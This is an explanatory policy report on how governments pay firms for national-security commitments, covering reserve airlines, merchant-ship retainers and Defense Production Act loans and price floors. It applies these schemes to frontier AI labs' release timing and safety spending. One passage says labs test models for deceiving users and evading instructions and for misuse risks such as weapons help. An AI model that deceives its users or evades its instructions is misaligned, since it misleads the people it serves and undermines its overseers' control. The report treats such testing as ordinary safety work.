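# Paying private firms for national-security commitments, and what such payments would do to AI labs' safety incentives

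## What governments buy from private firms, and the ways they pay

A national-security commitment is a firm's promise to do something, keep something ready or refrain from something because the state wants it for security reasons. States rely heavily on such promises. In the Persian Gulf War, commercial airlines carried two-thirds of the American troops who deployed, according to *Sustaining the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) Program*, a study for the Pentagon by Graham, Bracken and colleagues (2003).

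Keeping such a promise tends to cost money. An airline cannot sell seats on a jet that is carrying soldiers, and an inventor earns nothing from a device that has to stay secret. A firm's commercial sacrifice is the profit it gives up by keeping a commitment, including profit from customers it loses for good. Few firms will make this sacrifice unasked, so the government must compel, persuade or pay them, and it often does a little of each. Airlines join the reserve fleet voluntarily, but in a war the government could seize their aircraft under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law it uses to steer industry for defence purposes. Persuasion alone does not seem to go far. Graham and colleagues report that the airlines have indicated they take part out of commercial self-interest, not patriotism.

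Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar bargain. Officials and policy writers want them to provide models for military use, supply computing power in an emergency, and delay releasing models that look dangerous. How payment would affect these companies and their attention to safety depends largely on what the state buys and how it pays.

### Four kinds of commitment

The simplest thing governments buy is availability in a crisis, an option they may never use. For example, airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet pledge aircraft by contract and keep them ready for the military to activate, as the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains.

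A state can also buy new production capacity, meaning a plant, mine or pipeline that private investors would not finance alone or would finance too late. In October 2026 the US government used the Defense Production Act to put $42 million towards completing the Constitution Pipeline, a long-stalled 125-mile gas line from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That same week President Trump announced another $150 million under the act to raise gasoline and diesel output, which CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) described as the administration's latest effort to lower fuel prices. Officials decide what counts as national security, and they can define it broadly. The pipeline qualified because the president had formally determined in April that natural gas capacity was critical to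 defence. Roll Call noted that officials announced several of the projects beside Republican candidates in contested races.

Governments can also require suppliers to give them priority over other customers for goods that already exist or soon will. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*, a government order with a "DO" rating goes ahead of all unrated orders, and one with a "DX" rating goes ahead of both. The supplier is still paid for the goods, but it loses the freedom to serve a better or older customer first, and Commerce Department rules bar it from charging extra for priority. This is mostly compulsion, though the law limits its use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without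 appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A bill before Congress in 2026 would confine the power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

Finally, a state may want a firm not to sell or publish something. A secrecy order, for example, forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention. Such restraint is hard to price because the firm delivers nothing that officials can count or inspect, such as an aircraft or a factory, and they cannot observe the sales it would otherwise have made.

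### Forms of payment

A retainer is a regular payment for staying available, which the state owes whether or not it calls on the firm. The U.S. Code's *§53406 Payments* sets a retainer for tankers of $8.16 million a year per ship in 2025 and 2026, paid in twelve monthly instalments. The federal Maritime Administration (MARAD) describes these ships as privately owned and commercially active, so their owners collect the retainer on top of ordinary freight earnings.

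A use payment is the rate for the days or units that the state uses. A government that pays only for use spends nothing in years when it doesn't call on the firm, so the firm bears the cost of waiting and will want compensation. Graham and colleagues estimated that the necessary premium would be 20 to 40 percent under a scheme in which airlines bid in advance for the rates that apply in a call-up.

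The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with MP Materials, an American producer of rare earths and magnets, combines several other forms of payment. One is a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated quantity of output, often before the plant exists. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*, the Pentagon will take every magnet from a new factory for ten years, although the factory will not open until 2028. The deal also sets a price floor of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the raw material of the magnets. With a price floor, the government pays the difference when the market price falls below the set level. If the market price were $80, it would owe $30 on each kilogram. The parties therefore can't know the cost of the floor when they sign. It could be very high, or nothing if the market price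 stays above $110.

Mining Weekly's *MP Materials lands multibillion-dollar Pentagon deal* (2025) reported that the same agreement includes a $150 million loan and a $400 million purchase of preferred shares, with rights that could bring the Pentagon's stake to about 15 percent and make it the largest shareholder. A loan gives a firm money early, but the firm must repay it. A firm need not repay equity, but equity gives the state a share of the profits and, at that size, probably a say in how managers run the company.

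Payment in kind is any payment other than cash, such as access to government business, permits, energy or legal protection. The reserve airlines are paid this way. In 2003 their pledges gave them access to government travel and freight worth over $2 billion a year. The Pentagon needed no separate appropriation to secure the aircraft, which officials understandably like. But favours are hard to measure out. Graham and colleagues found that what an airline received bore little relation to its risk of a call-up, and that some aircraft brought in far more than others. A firm that builds its business around a favour also becomes vulnerable to losing it. Its dependence on the state is how much it would lose if the government withdrew its money, business or permissions.

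Retainers and use payments suit commitments to be available. Purchase commitments, price floors, loans and equity suit new plants, whose owners worry about financing construction and finding buyers for the output. The state generally pays only the contract price for priority. Governments have no customary way to pay for restraint, and the holder of a secret invention has to claim compensation afterward.

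### When a firm will volunteer

Suppose the government offers a retainer, and the firm is free to refuse. The firm compares a year with the commitment to a year without it. Seven quantities matter:

- F, the yearly retainer
- R, the yearly cost of staying ready (training, spare equipment, inspections)
- q, the chance in any year that the state calls on the firm
- D, the number of days a call lasts
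- π, the profit the firm loses on each of those days, and u, the daily use payment after the firm has covered the cost of the work
- K, the value of customers who leave during the call and never return

With the commitment, the firm receives F for certain and can expect a further qDu in use payments. Against this it spends R, and can expect to lose q(Dπ + K). It breaks even when the two sides are equal, so the smallest retainer it will accept is

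F = R + q[D(π − u) + K]

In an invented example, staying ready costs the firm $2 million a year, and the chance of a call in any year is 5 percent. A call lasts 60 days. During it, the firm loses $0.5 million of profit a day and the state pays it a net $0.3 million a day. The firm also permanently loses customers worth $20 million. The daily shortfall of $0.2 million adds up to $12 million over the call, and the lost customers bring the total to $32 million. Five percent of that is $1.6 million, and adding the $2 million for readiness makes F $3.6 million a year.

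Lost customers account for $1 million of that. A government that thinks only about daily rates will miss this cost. If it raised the use payment to $0.5 million, so that the firm lost nothing on any day of the call, the firm would still want $3 million a year.

In principle the government could drop the retainer and pay more for use. In the example it would have to offer a net $1.5 million a day, three times the lost profit. The expected yearly cost to the state would be the same, $4.5 million beyond the running costs. But most firms would prefer the retainer. With a 5 percent yearly chance of being called, a firm would be called once in twenty years on average, and would spend $2 million a year in the meantime without any payment from the government. It would also have to trust a government at war to pay triple the going rate.

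The lost profit π rises and falls with the market. Graham and colleagues estimated the retainers needed to keep enough cargo aircraft in the reserve fleet if the airlines got no peacetime government business in return. The retainers were $3.0 million in a weak economy and $12.0 million in a strong one, since airlines give up little profit by promising aircraft that would otherwise sit idle. Payment in kind can replace some of this cash. When the airlines had to make a minimum pledge of aircraft to serve government customers, the estimated retainers fell to $2.0 million and $8.5 million.

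Chenoweth (1990), in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, described the difficulty of balancing the military's desire for a high state of readiness with its desire for many firms to join. In the formula, stricter readiness demands raise R, and firms drop out unless F rises too.

The formula assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, but a small company might not survive a single long call. It also assumes that q is known, although the government may have a much better idea of q than the firm does. π has to be the profit on the days when the call comes, which may not be ordinary days. The formula's most serious limit is that it assumes the firm can say no. If managers expect the government to impose the same sacrifice without payment, they will settle for much less than F, perhaps for nothing.

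### What a frontier lab sells, and what it does before a release

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. They mainly sell access to those models. Consumers subscribe to a chat assistant. Businesses and programmers pay by the amount of text or code the model processes, or sign contracts that cover a whole workforce. The models run on computers that the lab owns or rents, and customers normally don't receive a copy.

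Such a company could make any of the four kinds of commitment: reserving computing power for an emergency, building data centres that the government wants, running the government's jobs ahead of other customers', or holding back a model. Holding back a model affects its core business. A lab spends heavily on training a model before it earns anything from it, and it earns most while the model is ahead of its rivals, which may last only weeks. During those weeks it can charge more and win customers who are choosing a supplier. Some of these customers will switch again when a better model appears, but others will stay because they have built the model into their products and trained their staff on it. A lab that misses those weeks loses sales for the length of the delay, and it may also lose the customers who would have stayed. In the formula, K grows along with D. There is usually no use payment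 to offset either, because the state is keeping the model from others and not using it.

A lab usually has several options when it decides whether to release a model. It can open the model to everyone, to a few vetted organisations or only to its own staff, and it can switch off particular functions. Before deciding, it does roughly three kinds of safety work. It tests the model to learn, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades instructions. It builds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, using separate programs to screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring for accounts that appear to be misusing the model. It also secures the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the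 model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot get the model back.

All of this takes staff time and computing power, and some of it causes delays. A thorough round of tests can use up part of the lead that makes the model profitable. Safeguards that block too many requests annoy paying customers, and tight security slows down the lab's own researchers. So a lab has a commercial reason to do some safety work, because a public disaster would be ruinous, but it also has commercial reasons to stop early.

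Government payment could shift that balance in either direction, and three outcomes would show which. The first is release timing: whether labs hold models back for as long as the danger warrants, rush them out, or delay them because delay has become profitable. The second is safety spending, judged by its additionality, the part of the paid-for work that would not have happened without the payment. Paying a lab for tests it had already planned does not make its model safer. The third is independence, meaning how freely a lab can refuse a government request it thinks unwise or wrong once the government is its customer, lender or shareholder.

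## Reserve aircraft and ships: paid with peacetime business or a yearly fee

The American armed forces ran short of transport aircraft in the Second World War and again in Korea, and turned to civilian airlines (Metzgar, *Set Up to Fail*, 2011). President Truman created the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) in 1951 to replace these improvised arrangements with a standing one. The government rewards airlines in CRAF with peacetime business, but pays the owners of reserve merchant ships a fixed yearly fee for each ship.

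### From pledge to call-up

The entry terms are demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008), an airline must commit at least 30 percent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four complete crews for each. It also needs a year's experience of comparable commercial flying. Military pilots and maintenance specialists inspect its aircraft, training and procedures before it can sign a contract, and the U.S. Air Force reviews its safety record and finances every six months after that. A well-run airline does most of this work anyway, so the yearly cost of staying ready is probably modest.

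The military assigns the pledged aircraft to three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilisation. In June 2007 airlines had committed 73 aircraft to Stage I, 304 to Stage II and 1,363 to Stage III, according to the Congressional Budget Office count in *Issues Regarding the Current and Future Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (Arthur 2007). To spread the risk, planners include at least one aircraft from every airline in the international fleet in Stage I, and take no more than about 15 percent of that stage's requirement from any one airline.

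The head of U.S. Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves troops and supplies for the whole military, can activate a stage with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. The command asks for volunteers first and considers activation only if they can't meet the need. Once it activates a stage, the airlines have between 24 and 72 hours to provide aircraft and crews. The airlines still operate the aircraft, but the military decides where they fly. The airlines also keep a narrow right to refuse a mission because of its operational risk.

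### How a pledge turns into business

Sections 9511 to 9515 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* contain the main law on the reserve fleet. Under section 9512, the Secretary may consider how much capacity each airline has pledged when deciding how much business to give it. In practice, the military converts pledges into "mobilization value points", and an airline's share of the points determines its share of the work. An airline with 20 percent of the points can claim $60 million of work in a year when the military buys $300 million of flying. Officials can adjust these shares to reward punctuality or types of aircraft they particularly need.

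Some airlines in the reserve do little of the peacetime military flying that membership entitles them to. In 2006 the big express carriers, such as FedEx and UPS, supplied between 35 and 55 percent of the reserve's long-range cargo aircraft, depending on the stage, but carried less than 4 percent of the military's cargo, measured by revenue. Arthur explains that these carriers usually sell their right to this business to charter airlines, which hire out whole aircraft. An express carrier therefore receives something close to a cash retainer, paid by a charter airline that earns the money back from the government.

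The large passenger airlines have little use for charter work either, since they sell seats on scheduled flights. Their main reward for joining the reserve is the City Pairs programme, through which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys tickets for officials travelling on duty. The programme already existed when the government tied it to the reserve after the Gulf War, when it needed to win airlines back. Metzgar estimated that the programme offered nearly $3 billion a year in revenue and that this made up about 60 percent of the incentive to join.

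However, revenue overstates what the airlines gain. City Pairs fares are discounted and fully refundable, officials can book them at the last minute, and there are no blackout dates. An airline flying half-empty aircraft gains from these passengers, but one that could have sold the seats at full fare gains little or nothing. For both these fares and charter flights, the gain is the profit beyond what the airline could have earned by using the aircraft another way.

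Airlines get no share of the military's peacetime flying for pledging aircraft to the domestic part of the fleet. If the military activates those aircraft, it pays prices it negotiated with each airline beforehand.

### Setting the rate

In the programme's first years, the military let airlines compete on price. The Department of Defense's *Ratemaking Procedures for Civil Reserve Air Fleet Contracts* (2015) reports that competition between 1955 and 1962 led to predatory pricing and to service that fell short on safety and performance. Congressional hearings concluded that the competition was destroying the industry, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares at the time, took over setting rates. After deregulation in 1980, the airlines and the military agreed to keep using the Board's methods and renewed the agreement every five years.

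Congress turned this custom into law in 2011. Section 9512 requires the Secretary to determine a "fair and reasonable" rate and leaves the method to regulation. Under the 2015 rule, the airlines send TRANSCOM their past costs and projected rates each year. Officials check the costs, negotiate, publish a proposal for comment and then set one rate for each class of aircraft, such as large passenger or medium passenger.

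The rate reflects the average efficiency of all participating airlines in the class. An airline with lower costs than the others keeps the difference, and one with old aircraft that burn a lot of fuel may lose money. Officials add a return on investment, normally the greater of a minimum return on operating costs and a full return on the capital tied up in the aircraft. They calculate the full return by assuming that an airline finances itself with 45 percent debt and 55 percent equity. Depreciation also follows a standard schedule, in which a new widebody loses 90 percent of its value over 16 years, whatever the airline's own accounts show.

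All of this measures what a flight costs the airline, not what the aircraft would have earned elsewhere, which could be a good deal more in a strong market. In an emergency, the rule lets TRANSCOM's commander set a higher temporary rate, partly because aircraft that fly troops to a war often return with few passengers or none. But the decision is entirely the commander's, so an airline can't count on a higher rate when it signs.

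### The yearly sums

The military's peacetime purchases come in two parts. The "fixed buy" covers flights it knows it will need, such as regular service to a base in Germany. The military guarantees this amount at the start of the year, and if it uses less, it pays for the unused part at the end. The "expansion buy" covers any other flights that come up and is not guaranteed.

From 1997 to 2001, the military's guaranteed purchases (the fixed buy) averaged about $300 million a year and its additional purchases (the expansion buy) about $280 million. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq raised total spending to an average of $2.1 billion a year from 2002 to 2006, nearly four times as much, but the guaranteed share fell from slightly more than half to about a fifth. In fiscal 2007 the guarantee was $379 million, and the Air Force expected to award another $2.1 billion. Most of the airlines' military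 revenue could therefore disappear when the wars ended.

The Pentagon expected this. It planned to station fewer troops abroad and predicted that the fixed buy would drop by 40 percent, to about $180 million on Arthur's figures. It therefore asked Congress for permission to guarantee up to 80 percent of its average spending over the previous five years, leaving out years of unusually high demand. Arthur calculated that this would allow a guarantee of nearly $450 million at first, although planners were discussing a figure closer to the old $300 million. Section 9515 now provides for such guarantees, which the Pentagon calls "assured business". They shift some risk to the government, which could end up paying for flights that it forecast but didn't need.

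More recent figures are incomplete. The Loadstar reported one year's awards as $287 million to Atlas Air, $160 million to Kalitta Air, and about $190 million to Air Transport Services Group's three airlines. These three companies' total of about $637 million is close to what the whole programme spent in 1998, without adjusting for two decades of inflation. The Loadstar may not have listed every award.

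The size of the fleet is also hard to determine. General Randall Reed, who commands TRANSCOM, told the Senate in March 2026 that CRAF had 253 aircraft and 29 carriers under contract, "the largest number on record" (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). Yet the Congressional Research Service counted 40 carriers in 2005, and 35 carriers with 1,262 aircraft in 2008. Reed may have counted only certain contracts and only long-range aircraft. But the long-range fleet alone had 905 aircraft in 2008, so differences in counting probably don't explain the whole gap.

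The reserve has been cheap for the government. The Congressional Research Service cites a RAND study which estimated that replacing CRAF's Stage II capacity with military aircraft would have cost about $1 billion a year in 1992 dollars, and replacing Stage III about $3 billion. Such comparisons somewhat overstate CRAF's value, because civilian aircraft can't carry the largest equipment, drop parachutists or safely fly into combat zones. They also leave out any premium that the government pays on peacetime flights. A trial that began in 2006 may give a rough idea of that premium. Military commanders in the Middle East invited cargo airlines to compete for deliveries to Iraq and Afghanistan, and hoped to save about $9 million a month on up to a fifth of the cargo going there. Part of that hoped-for saving would have come from using spare space on scheduled flights. Still, if the government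 can buy a flight for less outside the reserve system, the difference is in effect a retainer that doesn't appear in any budget.

### Three activations, and a war without one

The first activation, from 18 August 1990 to 24 May 1991, was by far the largest. It reached Stage II in January, when the air war against Iraq began. The airlines flew 5,460 missions, carrying 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo, and the government paid them $1.4 billion. Commanders seriously considered Stage III in late January, but the war ended before they needed it.

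Afterwards the airlines complained more about losing customers than about the rates. According to Arthur, executives worried that competitors would keep the business they had been forced to turn away. Metzgar writes that many of the airlines lost significant revenue and market share to foreign rivals, which had no such obligation. Neither gives a figure for these losses, and executives negotiating with the government had an incentive to stress them. But several airlines acted on the complaint by declining to renew their contracts, and CRAF missed its participation targets for two years.

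The government made several changes in response. It guaranteed a minimum level of use for any aircraft it activated, so that an airline would not give up a jet that then sat idle. It changed the rates to allow for unexpected operating costs. It also made City Pairs a reward for joining. Only City Pairs addressed the loss of customers, and only indirectly, by making membership more valuable in peacetime.

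The second activation, for the invasion of Iraq, ran from 8 February to 18 June 2003. It covered only long-range passenger aircraft in Stage I. The military moved cargo on its own aircraft and through voluntary contracts.

The third activation came on 22 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Host's *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* lists 18 aircraft: four from United, three each from American, Atlas, Delta and Omni, and two from Hawaiian. They carried people onward from bases and temporary havens outside Kabul, and none flew into the city itself. Delta used spare aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Defense Department conscripts 6 airlines for Afghanistan evacuation*, so its regular passengers would have noticed little. The activation was small and the pandemic was still depressing long-distance travel, so it probably cost the airlines about as little as a call-up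 can.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, does not seem to have led to a fourth activation. Reed testified two weeks into the war and described the reserve as healthy and ready, without mentioning a call-up. In April he told reporters about rerouted aircraft and extra transport in the region, and DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) doesn't mention an activation either. Americans stranded in the region left largely by other means. The administration had organised nearly 50 flights for them by 12 March, according to Lewis's *US has arranged nearly 50 charter flights from Middle East* (2026). According to Papp's *Warren*, TRANSCOM later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it had moved more than 1,500 people connected with the State Department, but that nobody had asked it to move other civilians.

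Three activations in 75 years is a 4 percent chance in any year, or about 8 percent counting only from 1990. Activations have been less common than wars, partly because the airlines would rather choose which aircraft to offer and the military would rather not use up the airlines' goodwill. In a crisis, airlines mostly fly for the government voluntarily at the agreed rates, knowing it could compel them.

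### The 60/40 rule and the charter airlines

Paying airlines with peacetime military business can weaken the reserve, because an airline that already flies mostly for the military has few aircraft left to add when a war begins. The Pentagon tried to prevent this with the 60/40 rule, a long-standing policy that an airline in the reserve should earn no more than 40 percent of its revenue from the government. Airlines that exceeded the limit risked being allocated less military business in later years. Arthur notes that the rule also protected airlines by making them less likely to rely too heavily on a single customer.

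Accounts of the terms differ, with Arthur describing a limit on revenue and Metzgar a limit on flying hours. The two limits would affect different airlines, because an hour of military charter may earn more or less than an hour of holiday flights. Flying hours are closer to the military's concern about spare capacity, while revenue is a better guide to whether an airline could survive without its government customer.

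The rule was looser in wartime. If an airline took on extra military flights to help avoid a Stage I activation, officials could leave the payments for those flights out of the calculation. This made sense because the military needed the flights and preferred volunteers, but it meant that the limit was weakest when military business was growing fastest. In 2007, four of the 33 airlines in the programme were over the limit. They operated only 52 of the more than 4,000 aircraft belonging to CRAF airlines, but three of the four mainly carried passengers for the military. Charter companies like these moved about 90 percent of military passengers, by Metzgar's figures.

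Those companies had been losing their other customers since the late 1990s. Travellers could book cheap flights online instead of buying package tours, and the big airlines moved into holiday routes after business travel slumped in 2001. Metzgar writes that the charter passenger industry's domestic profits fell from $1.5 billion to $200 million in about ten years. These figures are probably revenues, since Arthur puts the whole industry's charter passenger revenue in 1997 at $1.5 billion. The wars hid the decline, as military work rose from slightly more than 20 percent of the value of passenger charters before 2002 to more than 50 percent afterwards.

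ATA Airlines, one of the larger charter carriers for the military, filed for bankruptcy and stopped flying on 2 April 2008, taking 31 aircraft out of the reserve. Champion Air announced that it would close at the end of May, removing six more. That April a National Guard unit had to stay longer in a combat zone because the airline due to fly it home, almost certainly ATA, had gone bankrupt. World Airways' parent company entered bankruptcy in 2012 as the wars wound down, and the airline stopped flying in 2014.

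These failures had different causes. ATA collapsed because its commercial business was crumbling, even though the Pentagon was still spending around $2 billion a year on commercial flights. World's parent failed as its military work dried up, the danger that both Arthur and Metzgar had described. Dependence on the military wasn't the only cause, since fuel prices and low-cost competitors hurt the whole industry. But that dependence left these airlines without a second source of income when the first one weakened, and the government learned that a reserve can disappear through bankruptcy at short notice.

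Metzgar, an Air Force reservist who also flew for an airline, concluded that the 60/40 rule was making matters worse. Charter airlines could no longer find enough commercial work to stay under the limit, so the rule penalized them for a change in the market. Metzgar proposed five-year contracts instead of one-year contracts, and a higher permitted share of government revenue. This would probably have kept more of the airlines in business, but it would also have defeated much of the purpose of a reserve. An airline that depends on long military contracts is closer to a hired transport squadron, and the government should compare its price with that of military aircraft, not with the price of borrowing jets that normally carry tourists.

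The 2015 ratemaking rule bases the amount of business an airline receives on the aircraft it has pledged, and promises a contract to any willing airline that meets the technical requirements. It does not limit military revenue.

### A yearly fee for ships

The military also needs merchant ships, which the government secures mainly with cash. The Maritime Security Program, which Congress set up in 1996, pays owners a fixed yearly sum for each ship that trades internationally under the American flag and is available to the military in a crisis. Congress sets the sum by law, and it is the same for every ship, regardless of size. In 2023 it was about $5.3 million for each of 60 ships. Many of them belong to American subsidiaries of foreign shipping groups, such as Denmark's Maersk.

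The newer Tanker Security Program works the same way, paying the $8.16 million yearly retainer described earlier for each ship. It has ten tankers, so at that rate the government pays $81.6 million a year before using any of them in a war. Reed has asked Congress for money to expand the program.

The fee mainly pays shipowners to keep their ships under the American flag. Ships registered in other countries cost less to run, and Reed told the Senate that competition from them had reduced both the number of American ships in international trade and the supply of qualified American sailors. In the retainer formula, the cost of staying ready is large and continuous for a ship but small for an airline. An airline that leaves CRAF still flies American aircraft with American crews, but a shipowner who loses the fee may well move the ship to a cheaper registry, and the military then loses the sailors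 as well as the ship.

This makes the fee's effect easier to see, since anyone can look up where a ship is registered. But the registry doesn't show how many owners would have kept the American flag without the fee. Some ships do join the reserve without it. Owners have committed 18 tankers under the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, in which they promise capacity in an emergency, and only the ten in the Tanker Security Program receive the fee. The other eight may work in domestic trade, which American law closes to foreign ships. If they do, their owners couldn't switch to a cheaper flag without leaving that trade.

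Reed said the main agreement for dry-cargo ships would supply nearly 20 percent of the capacity for moving dry cargo out to a war and over 95 percent of the capacity for resupplying forces with it by sea. He was a commander asking for more ships, and his figures measure how much the fleet can carry. They don't show whether a smaller fee would have secured it.

The fee alone isn't enough, because an owner with no freight still has an expensive ship to run. Reed's statement also describes a virtuous circle in which more cargo leads to more American ships, and more ships to more sailors. The ship programmes therefore depend on commercial trade too, but the fee stays the same when government cargo falls, whereas an airline's reward shrinks when military flying falls.

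### What each design pays for

The retainer formula has to cover the cost of staying ready, the daily shortfall during a call-up, and the loss of customers who never return. The government-set rate pays reserve airlines for the flying and a normal return on capital, but it falls short when commercial flights would have earned more. The profit on peacetime business has to cover everything else, including the lost customers.

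That profit can shrink even when the airline needs more of it. Suppose the invented firm from the previous section, which wanted $3.6 million a year, earns extra profit equal to 10 percent of revenue on government flights, compared with its next-best use of the aircraft. It then needs $36 million of government business a year. If that business falls by 40 percent, as the Pentagon expected of the fixed buy in 2007, the extra profit drops to $2.16 million, which is $1.44 million less than the firm wanted. A commercial boom could also leave the firm short, even if the government bought as much as before. Because the firm could fill its aircraft with other customers, the extra profit might shrink to 5 percent, and the firm would lose more profit in a call-up.

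The reserve can survive a decline in business because airlines divide the business according to their pledges. If ten equal airlines share $360 million, each gets $36 million. If the total drops to $216 million, each gets $21.6 million and some will leave. Once four have left, the remaining six get $36 million each again and have no further reason to leave. The military has then lost 40 percent of its reserve aircraft, in line with the fall in business. Whether this matters depends on how many it had before. Before 2002, about $580 million of business a year attracted more aircraft than the war plans required, so the reserve had room to shrink, and the government may even have been paying too much.

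Growth in military business also causes problems. When the wars quadrupled military spending on flights, the reward rose far above what was needed to keep most airlines in the programme. The surplus went mainly to a few specialists. In 2006 three companies received about 80 percent of military spending on cargo flights, and four small airlines took more than 80 percent of military passenger revenue. Across the whole industry, military business was less than 5 percent of cargo revenue and less than 2 percent of passenger revenue. A fixed fee would not have risen with spending, so it would have given no airline a reason to reorganise around the war.

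Paying with business also means that, to keep its reserve, the government has to go on buying flights from the members even when its own aircraft could do the work or another airline would do it for less. In 2008 General Norton Schwartz, then head of TRANSCOM, warned Congress against buying too many military transport aircraft, because they would compete in peacetime for the cargo that rewarded the airlines. A shipowner's fee creates no such obligation, but Congress has to fund it every year. Because the law sets the fee in dollars, it doesn't rise automatically when crews become more expensive or when freight rates make other work more attractive.

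The yearly fee for ships covers the steady cost of readiness well, but it is less suited to the cost of being called up, which varies with the market. A shipowner who loses a regular customer to a foreign line during a war gets the same fee as one who loses nobody. Airlines are in roughly the same position, because their share of government travel depends on what they pledged, not on what they lost. Neither design pays for lost customers afterward, so a firm has to estimate the loss in advance and decide whether the yearly reward is enough.

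For the airlines, that guess may be getting harder because new long-range aircraft are scarce. CRAF's programme manager, David Atkinson, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a couple of member companies were already struggling with the cost and availability of replacements, but did not expect any to leave. The Air Force's mobility chief warned that the shortage could hurt the military's ability to rely on the reserve, according to Aviation Week's *USAF*. An airline with too few aircraft for its own customers gives up more by pledging one, so the military's peacetime flying would have to become more profitable to compensate.

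## Defense Production Act Title III: loans, purchase commitments and price floors

The reserve programmes pay for aircraft and ships that already exist. When the military needs something that American industry doesn't yet make enough of, the government often turns to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title III of the act lets the government take on some of the cost or risk of building new capacity.

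### The Act's three working parts

The original Act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The expired titles covered property requisition, price and wage controls, labour disputes, and consumer and real estate loans. The government can therefore no longer take ownership of a firm's property under the Act, but it can still direct how the firm uses it.

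That power comes from Title I, the legal basis for the mandatory priority orders described earlier. In 2026 officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, so AI companies have reason to take the possibility of compulsion seriously.

Title VII contains the definitions and several powers that involve no payment. The president can require any person to provide information needed to administer the Act, and the fine for refusing is at most $10,000. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, such as the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, in which competing companies coordinate under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust claims.

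All three titles depend on the meaning of "national defense", which has grown well beyond weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current definition includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has also designated energy as a strategic and critical material.

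### What Title III allows, and its limits

Title III has three main sections. Section 301 lets the government guarantee a private loan, which means it repays the lender if the borrower can't. Section 302 lets it lend the money itself. Section 303 is the broadest and covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies.

Before using section 303, the president must personally find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without government action, and that the proposed support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. The second condition is a test of additionality. The president can delegate the finding required for loans and guarantees to the head of an agency.

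For loans and guarantees totaling more than $50 million, the president only has to notify the responsible committees. But Congress must pass a law to approve section 303 support that totals more than $50 million for a single shortfall.

However, the president can waive both the finding and the vote in Congress during a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defence. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023 for defence supply chains, and President Trump used it for five energy programmes in April 2026. The waiver is useful in a real emergency, when a debate could delay a $60 million contract by months. But it also removes the additionality test, and the president decides when to use the waiver.

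The money comes from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. The Fund can generally carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money at the end of a fiscal year, and any excess goes back to the Treasury. This limit gives officials a reason to commit money quickly. It may also make it hard to hold a large reserve for payments of unknown size, such as those under a price floor.

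Spending has grown quickly. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, more than twice the $13.1 billion total. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

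### An Act that keeps almost expiring

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few months. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a defence law of December 2025 moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

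A stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry of most of the Act's powers from September to 11 December 2026. The law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The next stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), was before the House on 8 December and would continue general government funding until 19 March 2027. Unless Congress also extends the Act's own expiry date, most of its powers will end on 11 December.

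In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the powers to September 2031. By August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

A lapse in the Defense Production Act does limited damage because parts of the Act stay in force. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, published by the law firm Haynes Boone during the 2025 lapse, explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, but that the Act let them keep carrying out contracts they had already signed. The same clause presumably protects a company that already has a Title III contract. A company still negotiating one would have to wait, and could not be sure of getting the same terms afterwards. The provisions on voluntary agreements never expire.

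### Aluminium in the Korean War

The government made its first large purchase commitments during the Korean War, when it wanted much more aluminium for aircraft. The three American producers, Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser, were wary of building smelters that might stand idle once the fighting stopped. So the government promised that for five years it would buy any metal from the new smelters that the companies couldn't sell elsewhere. It also let them deduct the cost of the smelters from their taxable income faster than usual.

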